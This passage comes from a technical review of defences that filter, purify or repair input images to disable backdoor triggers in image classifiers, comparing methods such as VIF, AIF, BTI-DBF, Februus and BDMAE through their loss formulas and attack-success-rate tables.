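| 5x5 patch | 2.30 | 2.52 | 11.27 |
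| 11x11 patch | 6.33 | 3.89 | 31.07 |
| 17x17 patch | 22.52 | 5.41 | 55.60 |
| 23x23 patch | 64.41 | 7.22 | 77.73 |
| 10% noise | 1.01 | 1.22 | 7.10 |
| 30% noise | 1.26 | 1.44 | 27.57 |
| 50% noise | 27.59 | 0.74 | 67.33 |
| 70% noise | 49.37 | 0.22 | 80.80 |

The KL penalty matters far more here than against small patches. IF let through most of the 23x23 patches, which cover just over half the image, while VIF kept ASR at about 7%. But even with VIF, only about one in six images with the largest patch got its true label, assuming the classifier started near 95% clean accuracy like the others on CIFAR-10. Do and colleagues consider this unavoidable for a filter, since the trigger has replaced or obscured much of the object. They suggest rejecting an image if filtering changes its predicted label.

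VIF failed worst when the attacker changed the target labels, not when the trigger was larger. In an all-target attack, the trigger makes the model predict the next class, so it labels a 3 as a 4. VIF kept the ASR of these attacks below 7% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On MNIST, usually the easiest dataset, ASR was 49.67% for patches and 63.58% for sample-specific triggers, compared with 2.36% and 1.25% when all triggered images had the same target label.

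The drop in BA almost exactly matched the remaining ASR, which suggests that nearly all the errors came from triggers that still worked, not from damaged digits. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases, so it did not reveal the failure. The cause is unclear, but the information limit alone was evidently not enough. A filter that Do and colleagues trained against synthetic triggers cut the two ASRs to 19.31% and 23.90%.

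## What is gained by training the preprocessor on synthetic triggers?

Do and colleagues call that filter Adversarial Input Filtering (AIF). They reasoned that VIF has to discard all kinds of fine detail because it trains only on clean images, whereas a filter trained on triggers could be more selective.

AIF is a form of image-to-image translation, in which a network learns to turn one kind of picture into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. The simplest way to train such a network is on pairs of images, teaching it to produce the second from the first. For a backdoor defence, the first image would carry a trigger and the second would be the same image without it. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so its training never rewards it for removing anything.

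A defender who knew the trigger could make any number of pairs by adding it to clean images. Otherwise, they have to invent triggers, and they can learn about the real one only from the classifier.

### How AIF invents triggers and learns to remove them

AIF builds on trigger inversion, which means searching for a pattern that makes the classifier give a chosen label. Neural Cleanse, the detection method by Wang, Yao and colleagues, works this way. For a class k, it looks for a mask m and a pattern that minimise

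−log p(k | x') + λ₀ max(‖m‖ − δ, 0)

Here x' is a clean image x with the mask and pattern blended in. The first term is small when the classifier confidently gives x' the label k. The second term steers the search towards small triggers, because it is zero while the norm of the mask, a measure of its overall size, stays below a limit δ, and grows once the norm exceeds δ.

AIF replaces this one-off search with a generator network. At each training step, the generator receives a random class k and 128 random numbers, and outputs a mask and a pattern. AIF blends them into a clean image with the same formula that attackers use. The generator's loss is

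L_G = −log p(k | x') + λ₀ max(‖m‖ − δ, 0) − λ₃ log p(k | f(x'))

The last term, which is new, is small when the classifier still gives label k to the triggered image after the filter f has processed it. The generator therefore learns to produce triggers that the current filter fails to remove.

The filter then trains on both versions of the image, with y as the true label:

L_f = −log p(y | f(x)) + λ₁ ‖f(x) − x‖ − λ₄ log p(y | f(x')) + λ₅ ‖f(x') − x‖

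The first two terms are the loss of Input Filtering (IF), applied to the clean image. The other two apply the same loss to the triggered image, but the target is still the clean original x. When a synthetic trigger changes a pixel's brightness from 0.3 to 1 (white), the filter's error at that pixel is 0.7 if it leaves the pixel white and zero if it restores the original value.

Do and colleagues first trained the generator and the filter separately for 100 passes through the data, then updated them in turn. The filter was a plain autoencoder without VIF's penalty on the code. Like VIF, AIF needs labelled clean images and the classifier's gradients.

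As the filter improved, the generator could most easily defeat it by making its triggers larger, and the penalty in the generator's loss was too weak to prevent this. Large triggers hide the object, so the filter had little to restore it from. Training on large triggers also made the filter worse at reproducing clean images.

The solution was to limit the mask's norm directly. Whenever the norm exceeds δ, AIF multiplies the whole mask by δ/‖m‖. δ was set to 0.05, so a mask with a norm of 0.2 would have every value reduced to a quarter of its original size.

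Do and colleagues tested this limit with five attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The limit preserved more clean accuracy in all ten cases and gave a higher BA in eight, but it also raised ASR in seven. The largest difference in ASR was for blended pictures on GTSRB, where it was 7.47% with the limit and 0.92% without it. The limit therefore mainly protects the rest of the image, and it makes trigger removal somewhat less effective.

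### AIF compared with VIF

The table shows the ASR of each attack in percent, first with VIF and then with AIF.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ (patches) | 2.36 / 3.80 | 2.52 / 2.37 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 9.28 / 7.85 |
| Noise-BI+ (blended noise) | 0.04 / 0.15 | 1.22 / 1.14 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 11.51 / 12.56 |
| Image-BI+ (blended pictures) | 0.11 / 0.11 | 10.52 / 1.96 | 12.12 / 7.47 | 14.32 / 18.40 |
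| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 1.25 / 1.14 | 3.07 / 5.30 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 11.55 / 10.43 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.48 / 0.15 | 3.96 / 1.22 | 3.67 / 0.50 | 8.30 / 12.82 |

AIF's clearest advantage over VIF is on CIFAR-10. It almost completely removed blended-picture triggers, which VIF removed least well, and raised their BA from 78.6% to 88.0%. It also reduced clean accuracy less, by 4.3 to 5.6 points for the backdoored classifiers compared with 6.4 to 8.0 for VIF. This fits the idea that a filter trained on triggers can be more selective.

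On CelebA, AIF let through more blended pictures and warped images than VIF, and BA was 1.4 to 3.6 points lower for all five attacks. Which filter works better therefore depends on the dataset.

IF is a better baseline for judging the synthetic triggers, because AIF adds them to IF's loss and changes little else. Adding them cut the ASR of blended pictures by more than two thirds on all three datasets of photographs, and did the same for sample-specific triggers on CIFAR-10. AIF's synthetic triggers and VIF's limit on the information in the code therefore both fix much of what plain filtering misses. Do and colleagues note that VIF is simpler to train than AIF.

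VIF is also safer against large triggers. With 23x23 patches on CIFAR-10, AIF's ASR was 28.07%, about four times VIF's. With noise at 70% strength, AIF's ASR was 31.41%, while VIF's stayed close to zero.

A likely reason for AIF's higher ASRs is that it has only learned to remove what its generator produced, while VIF's narrow channel degrades whatever passes through it, including patterns unlike anything in training. The limit on the mask, which keeps the synthetic triggers small, is a less likely cause, because removing it raised AIF's two ASRs slightly, to 29.96% and 38.74%.

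### Inverting the trigger through the classifier's features

AIF's generator has to find a pattern for each class in turn, because the attacker's chosen label is unknown. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by starting from clean images. Its method, BTI-DBF, first identifies the internal features the classifier needs to recognise clean images, then looks for a trigger among the rest.

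It divides the classifier into convolutional layers, which turn an image x into a set of features h(x), and final layers, which turn the features into a label. It then learns a feature mask s, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature, by minimising

−log p(y | s * h(x)) + log p(y | (1 − s) * h(x))

The first term is small when the features that s selects are enough to predict the true label, and the second is small when the remaining features give the wrong answer. All the mask values start at zero, so features that clean images hardly use probably stay in the remainder. These should include any feature that responds only to a trigger.

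Next, a generator g learns to add triggers to images. It minimises

‖s * (h(x) − h(g(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − s) * (h(x) − h(g(x)))‖

while keeping the distance between x and g(x) below a limit τ. The generated image should therefore look like the original and have similar benign features, but differ as much as possible in the others. No target label appears in the formula. And because g receives the image itself, it can produce a different trigger for each one, which AIF's generator cannot.

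Xu and colleagues use these images in two defences. One fine-tunes the classifier on them with correct labels. The other leaves the classifier alone and trains a purifier f to reverse what the generator did. For each generated image, the purifier's loss is

−log p(y | f(g(x))) + ‖h(x) − h(f(g(x)))‖ + ‖x − f(g(x))‖

The three terms compare the purified image with the clean original by label, features and pixels. A second copy of the loss, with x in place of g(x), trains the purifier to leave clean images unchanged. Without this second copy, clean accuracy dropped sharply in the experiments with a BadNets patch.

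The procedure runs five times. From the second round on, the generator trains on the purifier's output, so it learns to produce triggers that the purifier still fails to remove. This is similar to the adversarial training in AIF, but each network trains for longer before switching to the other.

Both the generator and the purifier are U-Nets, a design with direct connections from encoder to decoder. Similar connections made one of the VIF filters useless because they let it copy the patch. Here copying the patch increases the loss, so the purifier can still use these connections for the rest of the image.

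Xu and colleagues gave the defence 5% of the clean training images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The table shows ASR in percent, then the clean accuracy lost in percentage points, for the five attacks they tried on all three datasets. BppAttack's trigger is a slight reduction in the number of colours.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 1.23 / 2.54 | 1.10 / 3.84 | 7.90 / 4.60 |
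| Blended (noise) | 1.00 / 3.95 | 0.48 / 2.61 | 1.41 / 3.51 |
| WaNet (warping) | 1.60 / 5.39 | 0.00 / 3.61 | 0.14 / 5.08 |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 3.73 / 3.86 | 0.00 / 3.27 | 9.40 / 4.24 |
| BppAttack (colour reduction) | 2.52 / 4.49 | 0.76 / 3.89 | 6.27 / 3.34 |

Without a defense, every attack had an ASR above 97%, so the purifier stopped most triggers of every kind, including on larger photographs than Do and colleagues used. It also stopped most triggers in several harder tests on CIFAR-10. ASR was 4.97% for a 15x15 patch and at most 5.72% for all-target attacks.

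Xu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, in which the features outside the mask can classify clean images correctly too. That should make the two groups harder to separate, but ASR rose only to 5.32%.

They did not measure recovered accuracy, which is an important gap. (Their "BA" is benign accuracy, called CA here.) A 15x15 patch covers more than a fifth of the image, so many of the purified images may still get a wrong label.

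The defence also depends on the feature mask and on more than one round of training. With only one round, the purifier left an ASR of 16.27% for the BadNets patch and 21.18% for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. Without the feature mask, the ASR for BadNets was 21.66%.

The patch is a surprising weak point, since it is the simplest trigger. One possible reason is that the features of BadNets triggers are less prominent than those of other attacks, according to the slides for *BAN*, a method for detecting backdoored classifiers. A defence that expects a large difference between benign and backdoor features may therefore miss them.

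The choice of layer also affects whether the generated triggers work. For the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues found that triggers generated using features from the last convolutional layer produced the attacker's target label in every run. With features from three earlier layers, the triggers did so in 8% to 32% of runs.

Results were best with the limit τ between 0.2 and 0.3. A defender has no real triggers to tune τ on, so they would have to assume that this range suits their own images.

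### Rejecting images instead of relabelling them

A filter can serve as a detector if the system rejects any image whose label changes after filtering, as Do and colleagues suggest. If the label stays the same, the system returns the original prediction, so the filter introduces no new errors in the images that remain.

With AIF on CIFAR-10, this test caught 94.1% to 99.1% of triggered images, depending on the attack, but also rejected about 8% to 9% of clean images. Xu and colleagues tried the same test with their purifier and caught 88.5% to 99.0% of triggered images.

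*Defending Deep Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attack by Using De-Trigger Autoencoder* (Kwon, 2025) uses this comparison as the main defence. An autoencoder removes the trigger, and the method flags the image as a backdoor sample if its predicted label changes. It detected 91.5% of backdoor samples on MNIST, 82.3% on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 90.9% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on legitimate images was 96.1%, 89.6% and 91.2% on the same datasets. The detection rates don't show how often a filtered image would get its true label.

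### Generators that repair the classifier

Two other defences train networks to generate triggers, which they use to check a classifier for a backdoor or to retrain it. They are easy to confuse with AIF and BTI-DBF's purifier because they also involve GANs or adversarial training, but neither cleans input images.

In *GangSweep* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2020), the defender trains one generator per label to make small changes to images that cause the suspect classifier to output that label. For an ordinary label, the changes tend to vary from image to image, but for the attacker's target label they tend to look alike and resemble the real trigger. Zhu and colleagues call this a GAN, although the generator trains against the classifier instead of a discriminator that compares generated images with real ones.

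Once GangSweep has identified the target label, the defender adds the recovered trigger to clean images and fine-tunes the classifier on them with their correct labels. This cut the ASR of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 from 99.0% to 0.44%. The reduction was smaller for a different attack on ten ImageNet classes, from 76.8% to 9.60%.

GangSweep's detection test seems poorly suited to sample-specific triggers. It applies the change generated for one image to other images of the same class and checks whether it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The input-aware attack trains its triggers not to work on other images, so even perfectly recovered triggers could fall below that threshold.

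*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) collects real triggers instead of inventing them. It first retrains a copy of the classifier on images with random noise, which weakens the backdoor. The original and the copy then run side by side, and the system quarantines any image they classify differently. Many of these images should contain the attacker's trigger.

After collecting 200 quarantined images, the defender uses them and 500 clean images to train a CycleGAN, a translation network that learns from two unpaired sets of images. The CycleGAN learns to add the trigger to clean images, and the defender uses the results, with correct labels, to retrain both classifiers. In the main experiments, this brought ASR below 4% for all eight backdoored classifiers, and to zero for several. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 5.8 points.

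A CycleGAN trains two translators, one for each direction. Veldanda and colleagues use only the one that adds triggers. The other would turn quarantined images into clean ones, which is what a preprocessor needs to do.

Learning from real triggers also means waiting for an attack. Until then, the partly repaired classifier is the main protection, and it still had an ASR of 35.22% for a face-recognition backdoor triggered by sunglasses. For this backdoor, the final ASR came close to zero only when more than about 4% of incoming images carried the trigger. An attacker who used the trigger rarely could stay below that level, though this would also limit the damage.

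### How closely do invented triggers have to match real ones?

The main objection to AIF and BTI-DBF is that a filter trained on synthetic triggers may work only as far as those triggers resemble the real one. The input-aware attack tests this well because it has no single trigger to find.

Do and colleagues tried to recover its triggers with Neural Cleanse, then with a separate mask and pattern for each image, then with a network that produced a mask and pattern from the image, and finally with a network that produced the whole triggered image. None of the results looked like the real triggers.

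Xu and colleagues got similar results with five earlier inversion methods. They trained ten classifiers with different target labels and ran each method five times on each classifier. On CIFAR-10, the triggers recovered for the input-aware attack led to the correct target label in only 16% to 24% of runs, compared with 10% for guessing. BTI-DBF found the right label every time, so these triggers can be inverted, but it came two years after AIF and requires the feature mask.

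AIF's generator is at an even greater disadvantage than most of these methods because it never receives the image that its trigger will be added to. Do and colleagues justify the blending formula by noting that it can produce any image. That is true only if the mask can cover the whole image and the pattern can vary between images, and AIF allows neither.

AIF does not seem to need synthetic triggers that closely match the real ones. Sample-specific triggers are hard to match, and AIF did worse than VIF against them on CIFAR-10, but it still reduced the ASR from about 99% to 5.30%. The match must also be poor for warping, because a fixed mask and pattern cannot move an image's own pixels. AIF still stopped warping more often than VIF on three of the four datasets.

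In the experiments without BTI-DBF's feature mask, success at inversion was also a poor guide to which triggers the purifier would remove. For the input-aware attack, the generated triggers led to the right target label in only 22% of runs, yet a purifier trained without the mask still reduced ASR to 8.62%. For the BadNets patch, inversion succeeded in 68% of runs, but the purifier left a higher ASR of 21.66%. Inversion did matter to some extent, since adding the mask improved both inversion and purification for nearly every attack.

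The objection is stronger for all-target attacks. AIF's generator searches for a trigger that produces a "4" on images of every digit, but the real trigger produces a "4" only on images of a 3. The search therefore does little to favor the real trigger. This may be why about a fifth of the patches still worked on MNIST, although AIF kept the ASR of all-target attacks below 7% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

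If the match can be this loose, much simpler triggers might do nearly as well. Veldanda and colleagues found that retraining a classifier on random noise was about as effective as retraining it on triggers from a targeted search. The equivalent for a preprocessor would be a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore randomly corrupted images. Do and colleagues considered one but did not test it, because they thought it too similar to a VAE. Testing it would have helped show how much of AIF's improvement over IF comes from searching the classifier for triggers, and how much from training on damaged images.

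## Can a GAN repair only the part of the image that holds the trigger?

VIF, AIF and BTI-DBF's purifier rebuild the whole image, while *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2020) repairs only part of it. It finds the region that most influenced the classifier's prediction, cuts it out and uses a GAN to fill the hole.

Februus is designed for triggers that someone could place in a real scene, such as a sticker or a tattoo, and that work on any image. It is also meant for systems that cannot simply reject a suspicious image, such as a self-driving car, which still has to decide what to do when it approaches a stop sign with a sticker on it.

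### Finding the region

Februus finds the region with Grad-CAM, an existing tool for explaining a classifier's predictions. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that record where in the image different patterns occur. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last convolutional layer and gives each map a_i a weight:

α_i = average over positions of ∂y/∂a_i

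Here y is the classifier's score for the label it predicted. The weight is positive if higher values in the map would raise that score. The heat map is then

heat = max(0, Σ α_i * a_i)

and Februus rescales it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a flower sticker on a stop sign makes the classifier predict "speed limit". One feature map responds to the sticker and has the value 3 there, and another responds to the sign's lettering and has the value 4 there. The sticker supports the prediction, so its map might have a weight of 2, while the lettering counts against it, so its map might have a weight of −0.5. The heat at the sticker is 2 * 3 = 6. At the lettering, the result is −0.5 * 4 = −2, which is negative, so it is set to 0.

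A trigger tends to dominate the heat map because the attacker trained the classifier to predict the target label when the trigger is present, whatever else is in the picture. Usually little else in the image supports that label. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) includes heat maps for several backdoored classifiers, which centre on the trigger if the image has one and otherwise on the main object.

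The second half of that finding is a problem for Februus. Without the sticker, the classifier predicts "stop" based partly on the lettering, so the heat map peaks there. Februus doesn't check whether the image is clean, so it cuts out part of the evidence for the correct label and relies on the GAN to restore it.

Februus removes every part of the image whose heat exceeds a threshold and fills it with a neutral colour, so a lower threshold removes more. Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each task, choosing the lowest one that reduced accuracy on held-out clean images by less than 2 points. This gave thresholds of 0.7 for CIFAR-10 and faces, and 0.8 and 0.5 for two sets of traffic signs. Choosing the threshold this way requires labels for the held-out images but no examples of the trigger.

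### Filling the hole

Doan and colleagues report that leaving the hole empty lowered accuracy by as much as 10%. They trained a generator G to fill it, using clean images with grey masks of random size and position because the defender cannot know either for a real trigger.

The generator trains against two discriminators. The global one receives the whole image, and the local one receives only the filled region. An 8x8 hole is just a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, so a discriminator that judged only the whole picture might overlook flaws in it. Each discriminator D minimises a loss known as WGAN-GP:

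L_D = average D(x̃) − average D(x) + λ * average (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Here x is a real image, x̃ is a repaired one and x̂ is a mixture of the two. The first two terms train D to give real images high scores and repaired images low ones. The third keeps the slope of the score close to 1 between real and repaired images. Without the third term, the score could become too flat or too steep for the generator to learn much from it.

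The generator minimises

average ‖M * (G(x, M) − x)‖ − γ * [average D_global(x̃) + average D_local(x̃)]

where M is 1 inside the hole and 0 outside. The first term is the reconstruction error inside the hole. The second rewards repairs that both discriminators score as real.

This training needs no labels, but it does need many clean images. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a different backdoor defence, argues that few defenders have unrestricted access to a comprehensive clean dataset and that GANs are difficult to train. Februus also requires white-box access to the classifier, because Grad-CAM uses its feature maps and gradients.

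### The original results

Doan and colleagues tested Februus on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, BTSR (Belgian traffic signs in 62 classes) and photographs of 170 people from VGGFace2, a face-recognition dataset. Every attack had an ASR of 100% without a defence. The other results, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Trigger | CA before | CA after | BA after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Flower | 90.79 | 90.18 | 90.08 | 0.25 |
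| GTSRB | Post-it note | 96.78 | 95.13 | 96.64 | 0.00 |
| BTSR | Flower | 97.04 | 95.60 | 96.98 | 0.12 |
| VGGFace2 | Flag badge or face tattoo | 91.86 | 91.79 | 91.78 | 0.00 |

The losses of clean accuracy are small partly because the threshold rule allows a loss of at most 2 points. It is more impressive that removals this small disabled almost every trigger.

On both sets of traffic signs, the classifier did about 1.5 points better on triggered images than on clean ones. This fits the way the heat map works, since Februus removes part of the sign from a clean image but mostly just the sticker from a triggered one, leaving the visible part of the sign alone.

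Februus is also fast. On a desktop graphics card, it took 6 to 8 milliseconds per image on the three simpler tasks and about 30 on faces. Doan and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as an acceptable delay for self-driving cars.

### Larger, multiple and adaptive triggers

Doan and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method by enlarging the Post-it note on GTSRB images until it covered a quarter of the image. ASR rose only to 1.93%, but accuracy fell to 80.61% because the GAN had to generate so much of the sign. Accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than about 14% of the image.

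This loss is still much smaller than VIF's with patches of similar relative size on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because traffic signs are more uniform than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they are probably easier to complete.

Using more than one trigger made little difference on faces. ASR stayed below 0.1% when two flag badges shared a target label and when different triggers had different target labels. With a single trigger split into separate pieces, it was 0.32%.

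A partial backdoor was harder to stop. Its trigger is meant to work only on certain people, here 50 of the 170. Februus cut ASR from 97.95% to 15.24%, with a BA of 83.61%. The classifier has to recognise both the person and the trigger before it gives the target label, so the heatmap may cover the face as well as the trigger. Doan and colleagues say they could have lowered ASR further only by losing more accuracy.

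The Februus paper also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the classifier to produce weak heat maps for triggered images. On BTSR, mild training had little effect on the defence. Stronger training reduced both accuracy and ASR and pushed the classifier's average confidence below 20%, which a defender could notice. However, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that backdoors trained to keep heat maps looking normal can defeat Februus.

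### Retests with the released GANs

Other researchers got much worse results, even for ordinary patches. Sun and colleagues, whose own method queries the classifier instead of using heat maps, used the GANs that Doan and colleagues had released but replaced Grad-CAM with two newer versions, XGradCAM and GradCAM++, to suit deeper classifiers. For each attack, they reported results at whichever threshold (0.6, 0.7 or 0.8) gave the best combination of CA and BA. This favours Februus, because a real defender could not choose the threshold this way.

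On CIFAR-10, BA was 87.0% with XGradCAM and 91.0% with GradCAM++, close to the original result. On GTSRB it was only 50.9% and 73.9%, and the triggers still worked on 38.0% and 14.6% of images.

The damage to clean images is clearest on faces. Clean accuracy on VGGFace2 fell from 95.5% to 65.5% with XGradCAM and 63.1% with GradCAM++. Accuracy on photographs with a trigger (BA) was above 89% with both, about 25 points higher. The triggers were small icons, and cutting one out left most of the face intact. In clean photographs, which had no icon for the heatmap to highlight, Februus probably cut out the features that identify the person.

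Part of the difference from the original results comes from the classifier's architecture. On CIFAR-10, with the shallow network that Doan and colleagues used, BA was at least 90.0% with both heat maps. With VGG-16, a deeper network, it dropped to 45.7% with XGradCAM and 77.5% with GradCAM++. But architecture doesn't explain all of the difference. Doan and colleagues used VGG-16 for faces and lost almost no clean accuracy, whereas Sun and colleagues lost about 10 points with the same architecture, and at least 16% of the triggers still worked.

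Triggers made of several pieces were also harder to remove than in the original test. An attack on CIFAR-10 that put small checkerboards in all four corners had an ASR of 33.9% with XGradCAM and 10.4% with GradCAM++. For the input-aware attack, whose triggers were irregular curves and shapes that were different for each image, the ASRs were 68.1% and 35.9%.

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* also reports a test with the released CIFAR-10 models. Its three attacks vary both the pattern and the position of the trigger. Februus lowered their ASRs from 100% to only 80.5%, 81.7% and 72%. This is surprising because the paper's own heat maps centred on these triggers. Perhaps the threshold, which was chosen for another classifier, left part of each trigger in place, and a backdoor that responds to many different patterns may need only a fragment of one.

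### Why the threshold is hard to set

The GTSRB results depend heavily on the threshold. The table gives CA, BA and ASR, in percent, for a white 2x2 square trigger. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 98.5% and ASR was 95.5%.

| Threshold | XGradCAM | GradCAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56.9 / 40.3 / 52.7 | 45.0 / 91.5 / 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 74.4 / 17.6 / 81.2 | 65.5 / 79.2 / 18.4 |
| 0.8 | 88.0 / 2.9 / 97.0 | 83.6 / 22.4 / 77.3 |

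None of these settings is usable. GradCAM++ at 0.6 stops nearly every trigger, but the classifier gets more than half of all clean signs wrong. At 0.8, most triggers still work, and clean accuracy is at least 10 points below normal.

The rule that Doan and colleagues used would not have solved this problem. Even a threshold of 0.8 lowers clean accuracy by far more than 2 points, so the rule would have required a higher threshold. A higher threshold would have removed even less of each image, and the trigger already worked on 77% to 97% of images.

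The rule would have done better on CIFAR-10. With a single coloured pixel as the trigger, XGradCAM at 0.6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and left an ASR of 7.8%. The results may differ between the datasets because of how much of the object the classifier needs to see. A traffic sign often differs from similar signs only in a digit or a small symbol, and the heat map is likely to peak there.

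Do and colleagues also computed heat maps from different layers of the classifier and found that later layers usually marked broader regions. The broader regions lowered ASR but also clean accuracy, much as a lower threshold does.

### Triggers without a location

Do and colleagues ran Februus against the same five attacks as their own filters. The released code had no script for training the GAN, so they filled the holes with a standard inpainting function from OpenCV, an image-processing library. They chose the layer and threshold that gave the best BA against BadNet+ patches and kept both for the other attacks. Each cell gives the ASR in percent, then the loss in clean accuracy in percentage points.

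| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ (patches) | 96.24 / 39.08 | 12.63 / 49.17 | 21.02 / 35.30 | 42.96 / 18.80 |
| Noise-BI+ (blended noise) | 100.0 / 2.30 | 43.59 / 26.73 | 75.75 / 43.40 | 93.27 / 11.76 |
| Image-BI+ (blended pictures) | 100.0 / 8.19 | 92.67 / 39.70 | 97.83 / 32.18 | 98.59 / 13.30 |
| Input-aware (sample-specific) | 92.40 / 9.90 | 49.52 / 53.43 | 70.02 / 21.27 | 99.98 / 5.60 |
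| WaNet (warping) | 80.46 / 25.43 | 98.70 / 55.80 | 70.10 / 33.18 | 97.30 / 9.16 |

This is not a full test of Februus. A trained GAN would probably have restored clean images better than OpenCV did, so Februus itself would likely lose less clean accuracy. OpenCV can't be the cause of all the loss, though, since Sun and colleagues lost 30 points on faces with the original GAN.

The ASRs depend less on the inpainting than on the mask, since almost any filling should remove a trigger that the mask fully covers, but no GAN can remove a trigger outside it. The high ASRs for blended pictures and warping therefore suggest that the heat map missed at least part of those triggers. Do and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM suits patches but not triggers that cover the whole image or change from image to image.

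*HaS-Nets* gives the related reason that an invisible trigger spanning the image can make the heat map highlight so much of it that too little remains for a GAN to reconstruct the rest. The heat map seems just as likely to mark only one area, leaving the rest of the trigger in the image, where it may be enough to activate the backdoor.

The BadNet+ patches also vary in pattern and position, yet Februus stopped most of them on CIFAR-10, using masks that cut the classifier's clean accuracy by about half. This is consistent with the idea that, in the test with the released models, narrower masks left fragments of the varying triggers behind.

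### Finding the trigger first

The later *A Defense Method against Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) first reverse-engineers the trigger with the kind of search Neural Cleanse uses, rather than using heat maps, and then repairs the image. The method is meant to process images in real time without harming clean ones.

In principle, a defender who knows the trigger can leave trigger-free images unchanged, which would avoid the main drawback of Februus. But the quality of the repair is limited by how accurately the defender recovers the trigger, and several inversion methods have failed to recover sample-specific triggers.

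## How does a masked autoencoder find and replace a trigger in a single image?

Februus needs the classifier's gradients to find a trigger and a GAN trained on suitable images to fill in the region it removes. Sun and colleagues designed Blind Defense with Masked AutoEncoder (BDMAE), which needs neither. It uses one ready-made masked autoencoder both to find the trigger and to replace it. It uses only the classifier's label for each image, not the probabilities, so it suits a classifier that users can query through a cloud service but cannot inspect. "Blind" means that the defender does not know whether the classifier has a backdoor or whether an image carries a trigger.

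BDMAE hides random parts of the image, fills them in with the masked autoencoder, and repeats this with other parts. It gives every part of the image two scores, one for differences between the filled-in version and the original, and one for changes in the classifier's label when that part is removed. It then tests the highest-scoring parts further and replaces those that still score high.

### Filling hidden patches

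BDMAE first resizes each image to 224x224, the input size of the masked autoencoder (MAE). It then searches for the trigger in a 14x14 grid of 196 patches instead of 50,176 pixels. A mask m is 1 for each patch to hide and 0 for each patch to keep.

The decoder receives the same learned list of numbers as a placeholder for every hidden patch. Only the grid position added to each placeholder differs.

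The decoder outputs colours for the visible patches too, but these are worse than the originals because training counts errors only on hidden patches. He and colleagues note that pasting the visible patches back over the output improves it. BDMAE does this for every restoration, which also avoids blurring those patches by resizing them twice:

x̄ = resize(MAE(resize(x), m))

x̃ = (1 − m̃) * x + m̃ * x̄

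Here x is the image, x̄ is the MAE's output at the image's original size, and m̃ is the mask at that size. The second line is the blending formula that attackers use to insert a trigger, with the MAE's output in place of the trigger pattern.

On a 32x32 image, each patch is only about 2.3 pixels wide, so its edges fall inside pixels. Depending on the type of interpolation, m̃ can be between 0 and 1 at those pixels, which leaves a little of the original colour in the result.

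Sun and colleagues used two MAEs trained on ImageNet, a Base version with 12 encoder layers and a Large version with 24. Their released code downloads a pretrained MAE. A different MAE must still have its decoder, which users normally discard after training because image recognition needs only the encoder. It should also predict ordinary pixel values. One variant trained by He and colleagues predicts each patch with its mean subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation, so the output lacks the brightness and contrast needed to paste it into a picture.

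### The similarity score

BDMAE starts with five rounds of five random masks, each hiding 147 of the image's 196 patches (75%). Sun and colleagues chose such a high share because it removes much of any trigger but still lets the MAE restore the object.

The method combines the five restorations from each round into one image, using only the pixels that the MAE filled in:

fused image = Σ (m̃_i * x̃_i) / Σ m̃_i

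Suppose four of the five masks hide a white trigger pixel, and the MAE fills it in with brightness 0.30, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.28. The fused pixel is the average of these four values, 0.31. The fifth restoration still contains the original white pixel, but its mask value there is 0, so the average excludes it.

This works only if at least one of the five masks hides the patch. With purely random masks, a given patch would stay visible in all five with probability 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. Because the image has 196 patches, about one round in six would leave at least one patch visible in all five masks. Sun and colleagues adjust the sampling to prevent this.

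BDMAE then compares the fused image with the original using the structural similarity index measure (SSIM). Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to match human judgements of image quality better than squared error does. When they distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways with the same mean squared error, shifting the brightness of the whole picture gave an average SSIM of 0.99, while blurring gave 0.71. SSIM's low sensitivity to brightness shifts probably helps BDMAE, because a restored patch that is slightly too bright should not look like evidence of a trigger.

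For a small window at the same place in both images,

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

where μ_x and μ_y are the mean brightness of the window in the two images, σ_x² and σ_y² are the variances, and σ_xy is the covariance. The constants are c₁ = (0.01L)² and c₂ = (0.03L)², where L is the range of pixel values. They keep the result stable in dark or uniform areas. SSIM is 1 for identical windows and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is negative if one window tends to be bright where the other is dark.

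Take pixel values from 0 to 1, so that c₂ = 0.0009, and suppose the mean brightness is 0.5 in every window. The factors with μ then cancel. In a clean area, the variances might be 0.04 and 0.03 and the covariance 0.03, which gives

SSIM = (0.06 + 0.0009) / (0.07 + 0.0009) = 0.86

Over a trigger, the original might have a variance of 0.09, the restoration 0.01, and the covariance might be only 0.001:

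SSIM = (0.002 + 0.0009) / (0.1 + 0.0009) = 0.03

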